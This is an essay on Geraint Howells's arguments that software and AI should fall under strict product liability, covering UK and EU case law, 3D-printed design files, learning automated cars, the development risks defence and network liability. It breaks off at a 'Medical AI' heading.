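# Geraint Howells on whether software and AI should count as products under strict liability

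## The legal question and why software was hard to classify

Geraint Howells is a British scholar of consumer law and product liability, the law on who pays when a product injures someone or damages their property. He held his first chair at Sheffield, headed the law schools at Lancaster and Manchester, and was dean of law at City University of Hong Kong. In January 2021 he moved to Galway as executive dean for business, public policy and law. A successor took over as dean in March 2025 (University of Galway, 2025). The University of Fribourg's teaching profile, *Prof. Geraint Howells*, lists him as currently Established Professor at Galway.

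One question runs through much of his work. If a faulty kettle burns someone, the manufacturer must pay whether or not it was careless. Does the same rule apply if the fault lies in a computer program? Howells thinks it should, at least for software that acts on the world. For most of his career the law gave no clear answer, because legislators had written the rules with physical things in mind. His main writings on the subject are these:

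- 1999: *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, on computers that could not handle the date change to 2000
- 2016: *3D Printing: The Limits of Contract and Challenges for Tort*, with Chris Willett
- 2017: *Product Liability and Digital Products*, with Christian Twigg-Flesner and Willett
- 2019: *Protecting the Values of Consumer Law in the Digital Economy*, with the same two co-authors, and *Protecting Consumer Protection Values in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, alone
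- 2021 or 2022: *Consumers and AI*, a short essay for a general audience
- 2022: *Interconnectivity and Liability: AI and the Internet of Things*, with Twigg-Flesner
- 2024: *Modernising Product Liability for the Technological Age*, a seminar at the University of Reading

### Three routes to compensation

Suppose a bug in a heating controller makes a boiler overheat and explode, injuring the controller's buyer and a guest. English law offers them three possible claims: contract, negligence and strict product liability.

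A claim in contract rests on what the seller promised. The law reads certain promises into every sale of goods by a business, including that the goods are of satisfactory quality and reasonably fit for the buyer's purpose. Robert Bradgate (2010), in *Consumer Rights in Digital Products*, a report for the UK government, stressed how little the buyer has to prove. If the controller is unfit, the shop has broken the contract, however careful it was. The buyer can also recover purely financial loss, as Bradgate had pointed out in *Beyond the Millennium* (1999). But normally only the buyer can sue, and the buyer can sue only the shop. The shop then claims against its own supplier, and so on up the chain, until the loss reaches the manufacturer or someone along the way has gone bankrupt and can't pay.

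The guest can also sue the manufacturer directly for negligence, but would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, which can be hard. Howells noted that a producer who did what the rest of the industry was doing will usually avoid liability, unless the whole industry was behaving unreasonably.

Strict product liability protects the same wide class of claimants but does not require proof of carelessness. Under the 1985 Directive (Council Directive 85/374/EEC, which brought this form of liability to the European Community), the injured person must prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. They can sue the producer, a business that sells the product under its own brand, or whoever imported it into the Community. A supplier is also liable if it does not identify its own source within a reasonable time. Producers include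 the makers of components as well as the maker of the finished article. The Directive does not provide compensation for the defective product itself or for purely financial loss, and it bars claims made more than ten years after the producer put the product into circulation.

### The wording of the 1985 Directive

Strict liability depends on there being a "product". The 1985 Directive defines a product as "all movables", including those built into other movables or into buildings, plus electricity. It does not mention software. The UK implemented the Directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which instead defines a product as "any goods or electricity". The term "goods" already had a long history in English sales law, but the sales cases gave little guidance on software. In 2010 Bradgate still thought it unclear whether the Act covered digital products.

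Under Article 6 of the Directive, a product is defective when it "does not provide the safety which a ...". A court considers all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use the producer could reasonably expect, and when the product went into circulation. A product is not defective merely because a better one arrives later. Howells called this definition circular and thought it could be read as starting from either what consumers expect or what they can reasonably demand of producers.

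Howells could discuss the millennium bug without deciding whether a program is a product, because the faults he had in mind were mostly in chips inside components, and a chip is plainly a movable. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer could treat "00" as earlier than "99". Howells thought the products were defective, even though a producer might argue that memory was once expensive and that customers would not have paid for two more digits. His reasons were that the danger was serious, the fix was cheap by comparison, and a corrected product would have been just as useful.

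Even a defective product does not always lead to liability. The development risks defence protects a producer if scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". The 1987 Act's version appears more favourable to industry because it depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the Court of Justice over this wording and failed to prove its case in 1997, though the Court read the defence narrowly. Following standard industry precautions is not enough, because the defence is judged against the most advanced knowledge that was accessible. The Court's Advocate General excused producers from knowing about research published only in Chinese.

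Howells explained the practical effect by dividing the history of a risk into five stages: nobody can know of it, someone discovers it, the discovery circulates but only a minority of experts believe it, a majority believe it, and it becomes accepted knowledge. He argued that in negligence a producer has to act only at the last stage, whereas under the 1985 Directive the duty to pay can begin once the minority view circulates. Strict product liability is therefore stricter than negligence, but less strict than its name suggests. Howells wanted the defence abolished because he thought the test of defect already leaves room to treat innovative producers fairly.

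### Goods and services

English law was stricter with suppliers of goods than with suppliers of services long before software existed. A seller of goods is responsible for the result, while a supplier of services generally promises only reasonable skill and care, which is the negligence standard. Bradgate's reason was that customers cannot reasonably expect a service supplier to guarantee an outcome. A solicitor may prepare a case perfectly and still lose, and a good doctor's patient may not recover. Making them pay for every bad result would make them insurers against things they do not control.

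The rule has exceptions. After a broadcasting mast collapsed, the House of Lords held in 1980 that the firm that designed and built it had promised a mast fit for its purpose as well as careful work. But such exceptions depend on the particular contract, and the 1985 Directive covered only movables, so it left out services. In *Consumers and AI*, Howells remarked that consumer law had coped "pretty well" with goods and less well with traditional services.

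Software can resemble a product or a service. A program that a firm writes for one client is like a contract that a solicitor drafts, and there is a fair case for judging the programmer by the standard of reasonable care. Embedded software, such as the code in a digital camera, is at the other extreme. The customer has clearly bought a camera, and if bad code stops it working, the camera is faulty. Standalone software, which is supplied on its own, is harder to classify. Bradgate distinguished whether a program is made to order or mass-produced from whether it arrives on a disk or over a wire, two questions that lawyers tended to conflate. The courts paid most attention to the second question, but the argument for leniency towards services bears only on the first. A company that sells a standard package to a hundred thousand people exercises no more personal judgement about each customer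 when they download it than when they buy it in a box.

### What the courts decided

In the leading English case, St Albans council bought a system from International Computers Limited (ICL) to administer the community charge, a flat tax on residents. A fault in the program overstated the relevant population by 2,966, so the council set the charge too low and had to pay too much to the county. The trial judge awarded the council £1,314,846. The appeal judges deducted £484,000 and some interest because the council had already recouped that money from its residents, but they agreed that ICL had broken an express term of the contract.

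In the Court of Appeal's *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), Sir Iain Glidewell considered whether software is goods. He said that a disk is goods but a program by itself is not. In his view, a disk sold with a defective program on it is itself defective, just as a car repair manual with wrong instructions is. But ICL had transferred no goods to the council, because its employee had brought a disk to the council's offices, loaded the program and kept the disk. Sir Iain would still have protected the council by reading into the contract a promise at common law that the program was reasonably fit for its purpose. His remarks about sold disks were not necessary to the result, so they did not bind later courts.

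They were influential anyway, and Bradgate disliked them. He pointed out that, on this reasoning, two people who buy the same program with the same bug have different rights if one buys a disk and the other a download. A file would be goods while it was on his hard drive, stop being goods as it travelled to a colleague's computer, and become goods again on arrival.

In the same year, a Scottish judge, Lord Penrose, reached a different conclusion. Beta Computers had supplied Adobe with a third company's software, in a package carrying a notice that whoever opened it accepted that company's licence. Adobe rejected the licence and returned the package unopened, and the two firms disputed the price. Lord Penrose held that the contract was of its own kind, with features of both a sale and a licence, and that a buyer who rejected the licence could return the software. Bradgate found this more convincing,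 because a person can read a book without the author's permission, but running a program means copying it, which requires a licence. The decision gave consumers weaker protection, since the promises that statute attaches to goods would not automatically apply. It also did not bind English courts.

By 2010 downloads were common, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales considered one in *Gammasonics v Comrad*. Comrad had agreed to supply a program for registering patients, booking appointments and processing claims on Medicare, the public health insurer. Gammasonics downloaded it from Comrad's server and never received a physical copy. The court held that there had been no sale of goods. Lawyers had expected that result for years, according to *Digital downloads not “goods”* (2010) on the law blog IP Whiteboard. The court saw weaknesses in Sir Iain's analysis but thought any reform was a matter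 for the legislature.

The longest of these disputes was about an agent's compensation. In 2013 Computer Associates engaged The Software Incubator to promote its software, which customers received electronically. When Computer Associates ended the arrangement, the agent claimed compensation under the Commercial Agents Regulations 1993, which protect agents who sell goods but not those who sell services. Judge Waksman found for the agent in the High Court in *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates UK Ltd* (2016). He reasoned that software is a commodity that people trade and that, although intangible, it can run only on tangible machines. He confined his ruling to the Regulations, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *Warning to all principals*.

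The Court of Appeal reversed him on this point in March 2018 and returned to the distinction between tangible and intangible things. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 had already given consumers separate rights in digital content, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) observed that the law on contracts between businesses had not been similarly updated. The UK Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which sided with the agent in September 2021. It held that goods are things that have a money value and can be the subject of commercial transactions, and that they need not be tangible. Supplying software electronically for a fee, together with a permanent licence to use it, could therefore be a "sale of goods".

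That ruling is the broadest of the four and helps Howells's argument, but it interprets a directive about commercial agents. The other three cases concerned sales law or the terms of a contract. All four were disputes over money between organisations. Nobody was injured, and no court had to apply the 1985 Directive or the 1987 Act. The EU first included the word "software" in its definition of a product in the 2024 Directive.

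A finding that software is not goods also hurts claimants more in product liability than it did in these cases. St Albans did not need the Sale of Goods Act because it had a contract with ICL, into which a judge could read a promise of fitness. The guest injured by the boiler has no contract with anyone. If the bug was in an app that the householder downloaded, and the app is not a product, the guest must sue its developer in negligence.

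## Why Howells would treat software as a product

### Embedded software

Howells treats embedded software as the easy case. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a wall, the car is unsafe whether the fault lay in the metal or in the code. In his Galway essay, he considered the final producer already responsible for such software. He was less sure whether the software company is also liable in its own right.

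That second liability matters if, for example, the car maker has gone bankrupt. The millennium bug had raised the same question about chips. Because a chip is a movable and component makers count as producers, Howells concluded in 1999 that someone injured by a malfunctioning chip could sue both the chip maker and the maker of the finished article. A component maker has a special defence if the defect results from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. Howells doubted that this defence would help with the millennium bug, because no manufacturer was likely to have asked for a component that could not cope with the year 2000. If anyone chose to use two digits for the year to save money, it was probably the software firm.

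The same reasoning applies to an outside firm that supplies code instead of a chip only if the code is a product. Howells (2019) made this point about automated cars in *Protecting Consumer Protection Values in the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The vehicle maker may be liable for a malfunctioning braking system as it would be for any other faulty component, but the software developer's liability depends on whether software is a product.

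Howells also noticed an odd gap in component makers' liability. If a chip sets fire to the burglar alarm that contains it, the chip has damaged something other than itself, but the 1985 Directive seems to treat the chip and alarm as a single product, so the owner cannot recover the cost of the alarm from either maker. The same gap would presumably apply to embedded code.

### Information and instructions

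Standalone software is not built into a finished product that a court could call defective. In their 2017 chapter, Howells, Twigg-Flesner and Willett proposed classifying it by what it does, regardless of how it reaches the customer. Under their proposal, strict liability should apply to software that does more than inform and whose defects can cause material harm, whether it comes on a disk or as a download, but not to mere information, whether on paper or on a screen.

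They thought courts could reasonably read the 1985 Directive this way. Their later work was more cautious. In their paper on 3D printing, Howells and colleagues found no clear answer in existing law and wanted legislators to clarify or extend it. Writing alone in 2019, Howells called the question moot but thought the trend favoured treating software as a product, at least where it "affects actions".

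This approach removes the anomaly that annoyed Bradgate, because a program has the same status however the customer obtains it. It also differs from the view of Sir Iain Glidewell, who thought that wrong instructions made a car repair manual defective. On Howells's approach the manual contains only information, so a motorist injured by following it would have to prove negligence. Howells already held this view in 2005, when he and Stephen Weatherill wrote in a textbook that the Directive would not cover dangerous information in a book (quoted in Mantrov, 2023, *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*).

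Howells and colleagues used the example of a CAD file, a computer design file that tells a 3D printer what to make, to explain why a wrong line of code should be treated differently from a wrong sentence. A person who receives information decides how far to trust it and then what to do. Because of that independent judgement, it is fair to hold the supplier of the information liable only for carelessness. A consumer who loads a CAD file into a printer makes no comparable judgement, and a defect in the file passes straight into the printed object. Howells and colleagues therefore compared the file to a defective physical product that damages another product.

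### One faulty file and three injured people

Suppose a company sells a design file for a bicycle handlebar clamp. A cyclist buys the file and prints two clamps at home, one for herself and one to give to a friend. The design is too thin at one corner, and both clamps snap. The cyclist breaks her wrist. Her friend falls and knocks over a pedestrian, injuring them both.

The cyclist has a contract with the company. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader who sells digital content to a consumer must supply content of satisfactory quality, and a file that makes the printed object dangerous will normally fail that standard. But a claim under the contract is worth little if the company is insolvent.

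The friend and the pedestrian have no contract with anyone. If the file is a product, each can sue its producer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The cyclist gains the same claim, which helps her if she bought from a reseller that has since gone out of business. If the file is not a product, the friend and the pedestrian must prove negligence. They might succeed against a designer who gave too little thought to whether the clamp would hold. They would usually fail against a shop that only resold the file, because a reseller is not normally negligent for not checking someone else's design.

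The friend and the pedestrian cannot hold the cyclist strictly liable either, even though she made the clamps herself, because the 1987 Act gives a defence to a producer who acts neither in the course of a business nor for profit. So if the file is not a product, nobody is strictly liable to them.

The result changes if the cyclist takes the file to a commercial printing service. The clamp is plainly goods and the service made it, so all three victims can claim against the service under the 1987 Act, even though the defect came from a file it had never seen. The cyclist can also claim in contract, because the 2015 Act arguably treats an agreement to produce and supply goods as a sale. The service might warn her that it promises only an accurate print of whatever the file contains. Howells and colleagues thought this warning could defeat a complaint about quality, but doubted that it would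 defeat a product liability claim for an injury, because courts would probably insist on a basic level of safety regardless.

| Who is injured | Printed at home, file not a product | Printed at home, file a product | Printed by a commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Contract claim against the seller of the file, or negligence | The same claims, plus strict product liability against the file's producer | Contract and strict product liability claims against the service |
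| The friend or the pedestrian | Negligence only | Strict product liability against the file's producer | Strict product liability against the service |

When a service prints the clamp, treating the file as a product only gives the victims a second strict liability claim, against the designer. Whether the file is a product matters most when consumers do their own printing. The example also assumes a commercial designer, and it is harder to say who should pay when the designer is a hobbyist.

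### The analogy with contract law

Howells's main legal argument is that contract law has already made this change. The Consumer Rights Act ended the uncertainty about downloads, at least for consumers, by giving digital content its own chapter, modelled on the rules for goods. The content must be of satisfactory quality and fit for any particular purpose the consumer has made known. If it is not, the consumer can seek repair, replacement, a price reduction or damages. Consumers cannot reject digital content as they can goods, but the price reduction can amount to a full refund. The EU adopted similar rules in 2019, adding duties on matters such as updates.

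Sellers are therefore strictly liable for poor goods and poor digital content. Producers are strictly liable for dangerous goods. Howells and colleagues regarded strict liability for dangerous digital content as a modest extension that completes the pattern. Without it, the person who has lost less has the easier claim. The cyclist can recover the price of a bad file without proving fault, while the pedestrian with a broken leg must prove fault to recover anything.

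A defendant could use the same history to argue the opposite. In 2015 Parliament gave digital content a separate chapter and left the 1987 Act's definition of a product unchanged, which suggests that it did not think "goods" already included software. The analogy is therefore better as an argument for changing the law than as a guide to what the 1987 Act means. Australia's consumer statute is more direct and defines goods to include software.

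Howells and his co-authors base their moral argument on what they call the need ethic, the principle that consumer law should put the protection of vulnerable consumers above business interest and self-reliance. A business can insure against claims or spread their cost through small price rises, while an injured individual often cannot absorb the loss. Consumers also know little about hidden risks and have no real power to negotiate a guarantee. These reasons apply whether or not what they bought is tangible. If anything, the authors thought, new technology puts consumers in a worse position because its risks are less familiar.

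They thought online reviews had not made consumers better able to look after themselves, because reviewers are rarely experts, may not have owned a product long enough to discover a hidden defect, and are sometimes paid for their praise.

The need ethic explains why consumers deserve protection, but not why strict liability should apply only to products. A patient is at least as vulnerable as someone who buys a CAD file, but the law generally requires the patient to prove negligence. Howells therefore needs another reason for treating software differently from services and information.

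### Three objections

The first objection is that the 1985 Directive covers only "movables". Because the Directive names electricity separately, one can infer, as Taylor Wessing (2024) explained, that it excludes every other intangible thing, so software counts as a product only when it comes on a physical carrier such as a CD. The Directive's stated purpose, a fair division of the risks of modern technological production, supports Howells. But under the same preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted in *VI v KRONE* (2021), liability without fault should apply only to movables.

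This is a serious objection to the claim that the 1985 Directive already covered standalone software, but not to changing the law, which Howells was willing to support. It is also unclear whether the UK's 1987 definition covers AI, and this uncertainty has practical effects. According to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society has warned that AI systems are not clearly products, so doctors and nurses may bear legal responsibility when a defective system harms a patient.

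Another objection is that software is a service. Howells and colleagues accepted the usual case for leniency towards services such as medical treatment, but saw less reason for leniency towards a printing service that only has to follow a file and use the right materials. One could say the same of a standard program, which its developer can test before release.

A product also remains a product when someone uses it to provide a service. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note from a barristers' chambers, describes a case in which a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The Directive did not apply to the hospital, which had acquired the mattress from a supplier and was only a service provider, but the mattress was still a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), which Twigg-Flesner helped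 to write, likewise treats a hospital that uses AI to look for cancer as providing a service, and the AI's developer as having supplied a product.

Bradgate saw a fair case for holding a programmer who writes software for one client to the standard of reasonable care. Howells's test depends on what the software does, so it would seem to cover a controller written for a single machine as well as one sold to thousands of people. That may be right, since a bystander is no safer when the code is made to order, but it extends strict liability further than the analogy with mass-produced goods supports.

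The third objection is that strict liability will deter innovation. ECIPE (2023), a Brussels think tank on trade policy, argued that developers would struggle to assess the risks of software that runs alongside open-source code or supports online services, and would then find it hard to buy full or affordable insurance. ECIPE preferred the existing practice of dividing liability between manufacturers and software developers by contract, because developers often do not know how others will use their code.

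Advocates for biotechnology had made a similar argument around 1990, when they wanted it exempted from strict product liability. Howells and colleagues observed that the industry thrived without the exemption. They also found no evidence that giving consumers legal rights to information and cancellation had harmed online shopping. They wanted very strong evidence of harm to innovation before legislators lowered protection, partly because a law that changed to accommodate every new technology would never be stable. Howells had conceded in 1999 that the threatened collapse of a whole industry "might be a different matter".

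The biotechnology example shows that an industry can grow under strict liability. The rule may still have discouraged some products, since nobody knows what companies would have developed under a more lenient one. The example also doesn't answer ECIPE's point that the author of code cannot follow it into every use. The component maker's special defence helps with this problem by protecting a supplier when the fault lies in the design of the finished product. The larger weakness of ECIPE's preferred arrangement is that a contract between a car maker and a software company can settle which of them finally bears a loss, but gives an injured pedestrian nothing. Strict liability would let the pedestrian recover first and leave the two companies free to divide the cost afterwards.

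### The newspaper and the chatbot

In 2021 the EU Court considered a case about harmful information. An Austrian newspaper had published a column by a member of a religious order who was an expert in herbal medicine. The column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, lost twice, and appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which asked the EU Court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

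In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. The Court regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The mistake did not concern the presentation or use of the newspaper itself. The reader could still try other claims, such as one based on fault.

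Howells's approach gives the same result for a different reason. He would say that the reader had judged the advice before acting on it, whereas the Court separated a service from the object that carried it. The Court's reasoning could more easily exclude software from strict liability, because one can also describe a computer as a medium and a program as its content. Mantrov described them this way, although he had set digital content aside for other studies. He concluded that if a faulty program in a heating appliance burns down a house, neither the appliance maker nor the developer is liable under the 1985 Directive.

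That conclusion is hard to accept when applied to the appliance maker. The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* describes the old law's coverage of embedded software as undisputed. The Court's reasoning also counts against the conclusion, because a heating program determines how the heater works, whereas horseradish advice does not affect how a newspaper works. A heater that starts fires does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Mantrov's argument is stronger for the developer, because there he relies on the word "movables".

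Howells's reasoning is harder to apply to navigation data. Suppose a digital map shows a road across a bridge that has collapsed. A driver who reads the map can see the gap and brake, so the map looks like information. If an automated car steers by the same map, the error can lead directly to a crash. On Howells's reasoning, the same error is information for the driver and part of an instruction for the automated car. The company that compiled the map may not know which kind of car will use it. The 2024 Directive deals with part of this problem by treating a continuous supply of traffic data as a service related to the navigation system.

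A chatbot's medical advice is harder still. The European Law Institute illustrated the problem with new versions of the horseradish case. In the first, a social media platform displays a user's post that says eight hours instead of eight minutes. The Institute would treat the post like a printed page, because the platform only displayed information. In the second, the platform's AI system writes the recipe itself from various sources and makes the same mistake. The Institute would hold the platform liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. It would do the same if the system had wrongly learned to show only the recipes with the longest treatment times.

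In all three versions, a person reads the advice, decides to trust it and applies the horseradish. If that judgement is the reason for excluding information from strict liability, as the 3D-printing paper argued, strict liability should apply to none of them. The Institute instead asks whether the system's own functions produced the error. Its test suits chatbots better, but it abandons the reasoning that made the CAD file an easy case. Howells's phrase "affects actions" does not settle the matter, because the newspaper also affected its reader's actions.

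Even if the chatbot is a product, the injured person must prove that its defect caused the harm. The Institute expects this to be difficult where software only prompted someone to make a decision. In an American negligence case, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a software licence left a clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. Black's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that the court held the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. Unlike clinic staff, who are trained to question a scan, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has no such training.

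## How strict liability would apply to AI, and who would pay

### A car that learns a dangerous habit

Suppose an automated car keeps learning after its owner buys it. At one crossing on the owner's daily route, people nearly always wait for the car to pass, so over several months it learns not to slow down for them. Then a pedestrian steps out and the car breaks her leg. She sues the manufacturer for strict product liability under the 1985 Directive. The car is plainly a product and its records show how the accident happened, so the dispute is about whether the car was defective.

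The manufacturer will argue that it sold a safe car. The Directive judges a product by the safety people could expect when it went into circulation, and at that time the car slowed at every crossing. The Directive also gives producers a defence if the defect probably arose later.

Howells answered this argument in his 2019 article. He argued that the defect is the product's potential to develop risky behaviour, which exists from the start. In his view, the manufacturer knew of that risk when it chose to use AI, and it should take responsibility for what it puts outside its control. He compared this to releasing a substance without knowing how it will react. To avoid liability, he argued, the designers should have programmed the device to avoid dangerous choices. He also cited EU guidelines that recommend human oversight and fallback plans.

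This argument has a broad and a narrow version. On the broad version, every product that keeps learning is defective on the day of sale, because it could learn something dangerous. The pedestrian then only has to show that the learned behaviour hurt her. Howells came close to this version when he wrote that putting a potentially dangerous product into the environment is a reasonable basis for strict liability if harm follows. But the Directive does not require absolute safety, as he himself pointed out in 1999.

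On the narrow version, the car is defective because its designers failed to stop it from learning to ignore pedestrians. This fits the Directive better, and the pedestrian has a good case because the precaution seems obvious. Her case would be harder if the car had learned something that nobody had thought to forbid. She might also need expert evidence that a safer design was feasible, which is much of what she would have to show to prove negligence.

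A court would also have to decide how safe the car should have been. Howells suggested at least as safe as a car with a human driver, and perhaps safer, since manufacturers promote automated cars as a safety improvement. The manufacturer's claims would matter, including whether it told the driver to stay in charge. He thought these questions no harder than those about medicines, which involve weighing benefits against side effects. But the comparison with human drivers is ambiguous. The car may have fewer accidents than they do overall and still be worse than them at this crossing, so the answer could depend on whether the court considers its overall record or its behaviour at the crossing.

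### Bugs, hacking and updates

Complex programs always contain bugs, and a manufacturer could argue that people who know this should expect less safety. Howells thought users might accept annoying bugs but not ones that could injure them. He likewise considered a connected product defective if it lacked adequate protection against hacking, because such attacks are a known risk. But a manufacturer that took adequate precautions would not be liable merely because a hacker got through.

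Howells illustrated the link between security and safety with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll. A stranger in the street could connect to the doll and speak to the child through it. Some regulators thought the doll might comply with EU toy safety rules, because security was not the same as safety. Howells disagreed, since the stranger could entice the child outside. The manufacturer could have prevented this by requiring anyone who connected to the doll to touch it first.

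The 1985 Directive imposes no continuing duty to monitor or update a product. If the car manufacturer learned that other cars were behaving the same way and waited six months before sending a correction, the pedestrian would have to sue in negligence over the delay. Howells suggested that lawmakers might need to revise the Directive to cover what producers do after sale. Contract law had already introduced duties to update digital products. In his essay for the University of Galway, he called these duties a "remarkable legal innovation" because they can last long after the sale. But they protect only the buyer, so they would not help the pedestrian.

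### The development risks defence

Even if the car is defective, the manufacturer may invoke the development risks defence and argue that nobody could have predicted what the car would learn at this crossing. Howells thought the defence should fail for AI because manufacturers knew that AI might make wrong choices, and so knew the source of the risk even if they did not know the particular risk.

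The five-stage scale in his 1999 article helps to test this claim. A producer becomes liable under the Directive at the third stage, when a minority of experts believe the risk exists, and in negligence only at the fifth, when everyone accepts it. The scale is easy to apply to the millennium bug, a specific fault that programmers had described in print. The car's habit is harder to place. Experts had accepted long before the sale that learning systems can learn the wrong thing, so that general risk was at the fifth stage. But nobody had discovered that this car would stop slowing down for people at this crossing, so this specific risk was still at the first. Howells's argument succeeds only if the court describes the risk in general terms.

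The history of the defence counts against such a general description. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces it to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in some 4,000 babies in Germany. Legislators introduced the defence to limit drug companies' liability for harm that science could not yet detect. Every drug company knows a new medicine may have side effects that its trials miss. If knowing the source of a risk were enough to defeat the defence, it would rarely protect the industry legislators designed it for. Howells could reply that a drug stays the same after sale, whereas the car manufacturer chose to sell something that would change and could have switched off the learning before delivery.

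*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case that Howells and colleagues cite as authoritative on the defence, gives him some support. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but at first had no test that could identify the infected bags. The High Court held that a producer who knows of a risk and continues to supply the product cannot use the defence. But the blood suppliers knew which defect a bag might have, while the car manufacturer knew only that the car might learn something dangerous.

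The manufacturer could also lose on the narrower ground that existing knowledge did allow it to discover the defect, if it could have run the software through months of simulated crossings and watched the habit form. Howells drew a similar lesson from the EU Court's 1997 judgment. Once a means of discovering a possible defect is known, the producer must choose between doing more research and continuing to sell while accepting liability, perhaps with insurance.

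Abolishing the defence, as Howells proposed in 1999, would remove the problem. The 1985 Directive allowed each member state to drop the defence. Izquierdo Grau, writing in 2024, wanted it abolished for AI or interpreted very narrowly, because manufacturers could otherwise use AI's unpredictability to avoid liability. Most stakeholders in the public consultation before the European Commission's 2022 proposal opposed abolition.

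### How much strict liability adds

Howells conceded in 1999 that strict liability and negligence might differ less in practice than in theory, because courts set a high standard of reasonable care. The difference is smallest for design faults such as the car's habit, because under either rule the court will ask what the designers should have prevented. Strict liability still helps the pedestrian, because she need not prove carelessness and the manufacturer has to prove any defence it relies on.

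Strict liability helps more if the fault affects only one car, for example because the factory installed a corrupted copy of the software. Howells and colleagues explain that the development risks defence does not cover such quality control failures. The manufacturer must pay even if its procedures were sound.

Whether strict liability or negligence applies to standalone AI depends on whether it is a product. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, thought those who develop, deploy or operate AI will mostly be liable only if someone was negligent, where no contract covers the harm. The taskforce named the Consumer Protection Act 1987 as an exception, for physical harm caused by defective products.

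### Making the insurer pay first

The UK has a way to compensate the pedestrian without first deciding whether the car was defective. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for harm caused by an automated vehicle and can then try to recover the money from the driver or the manufacturer. Howells expected insurers and manufacturers to settle these claims between themselves, because if a manufacturer refused to pay, its cars would become difficult to insure. Volvo had already promised to accept liability for its automated cars, and Mercedes and Google had followed.

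If a manufacturer refuses, the insurer has to argue about learned behaviour and development risks in the pedestrian's place, and it can better afford to do so. But the model relies on motor insurance, which drivers must already buy. Owners of talking dolls and heating apps don't have to buy insurance for them, so extending the model to these products would require a new kind of compulsory insurance or a public fund.

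### Hobbyists and platforms

The handlebar clamp in the previous section came from a commercial designer. A hobbyist's design could injure the same people, but a hobbyist is much less likely to have insurance or the money to pay them.

Howells and colleagues borrow an example from another legal scholar, Osborn. A student designs a simple widget for fun and offers the file online for five dollars. She sells one copy in the first three months. In the next three months the file goes viral and she sells 20,000, though she has done nothing more to promote it. Howells and colleagues do not think that sales figures alone should make her a trader under contract law. They would also consider how often she posts designs, how many different designs she offers and whether she advertises. Strict product liability is harsher, because even a single sale for profit removes the 1987 Act's defence for non-commercial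 producers.

They considered a category of "micro-producer", whose liability would be capped at a few hundred or a few thousand pounds. They decided against it because courts would then have to make two uncertain distinctions instead of one, and proposed keeping the existing rule, perhaps with a campaign to warn hobbyists. Howells also preferred a clear rule, under which people who ask for money must expect potential liability. He admitted that this fits poorly with a main reason for strict liability, that a business can absorb the loss. A judgment against the student may be worth very little to someone with a serious injury.

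The platform through which her file was sold has more money, but it neither made the file nor sold it on its own account, so it is not liable under traditional rules. Platforms compare themselves to shopping malls, whose landlords are not liable for what the shops sell. Howells thought the comparison weak where a platform sets standards and prices, collects payment and handles complaints. He preferred to compare platforms with credit card companies, which UK law makes jointly liable with the seller for faulty goods bought on credit. A card company may know nothing about the seller, but it profits from the sale and can spread the loss. He also suggested a milder rule under which a platform would be liable unless it prominently said otherwise. This rule would do little for an injured bystander, who never saw the platform's terms.

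### Network liability

Platform liability is one form of network liability, which would make parties in a supply network pay even where traditional rules would not. Howells's Galway essay describes a simple version, in which the consumer can sue any party in the chain and the businesses decide among themselves who pays.

In the earlier example of the guest injured by an overheating boiler, one company might have made the controller, another written the app and a third supplied the temperature data. Under the 1985 Directive, the guest must first identify a defective product, which may require access to all three companies' records. Each part may also have worked as its maker intended, with the danger arising from the combination. Under network liability, the guest could sue any of the three companies without identifying a defective product.

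Howells and Twigg-Flesner (2022), in *Interconnectivity and Liability*, argued that the traditional approach to liability could no longer deal with the way AI and connected devices interact. They called that approach linear because it follows a chain of contracts or looks for a single wrongdoer. They also argued that the use of new technology should never be a reason to give consumers less protection than they have elsewhere.

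Several of the main objections come from Howells's own work. In their paper on 3D printing, Howells and colleagues acknowledged that someone has to define the network. If a hobbyist has an item printed by a shop and sells it through a platform, the law must determine whether the shop, the platform or both are liable, and how they share the cost. They suggested a collective fund to reimburse whichever business paid, or an insurance fund that would pay victims directly, financed by a small surcharge on 3D printers and on each item that a commercial service prints. They accepted that network liability would be a radical break with legal tradition, since intermediaries are not usually liable for the goods they help others to sell.

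It could also be unfair to small firms. The guest will probably sue whichever company is easiest to find and able to pay. If that is the small company that wrote the app, it may have to pay for an explosion it did not cause, and then sue a much larger manufacturer to get its money back. If the manufacturer is insolvent, the app company bears the whole loss. A business can prepare for this through insurance and contracts only if it knows which networks it belongs to, and the author of widely reused code may not know.

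Network liability may also do less to make products safer. A developer has less reason to fix its code if others will pay for the resulting injuries. The businesses can restore that incentive by claiming against whoever was at fault, but this requires the expensive investigation that the guest avoided. An insurance fund with a flat surcharge has a similar weakness, because careful and careless producers pay the same. Network liability is therefore easier to justify as a way to compensate victims than as a way to prevent accidents.

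### Medical AI

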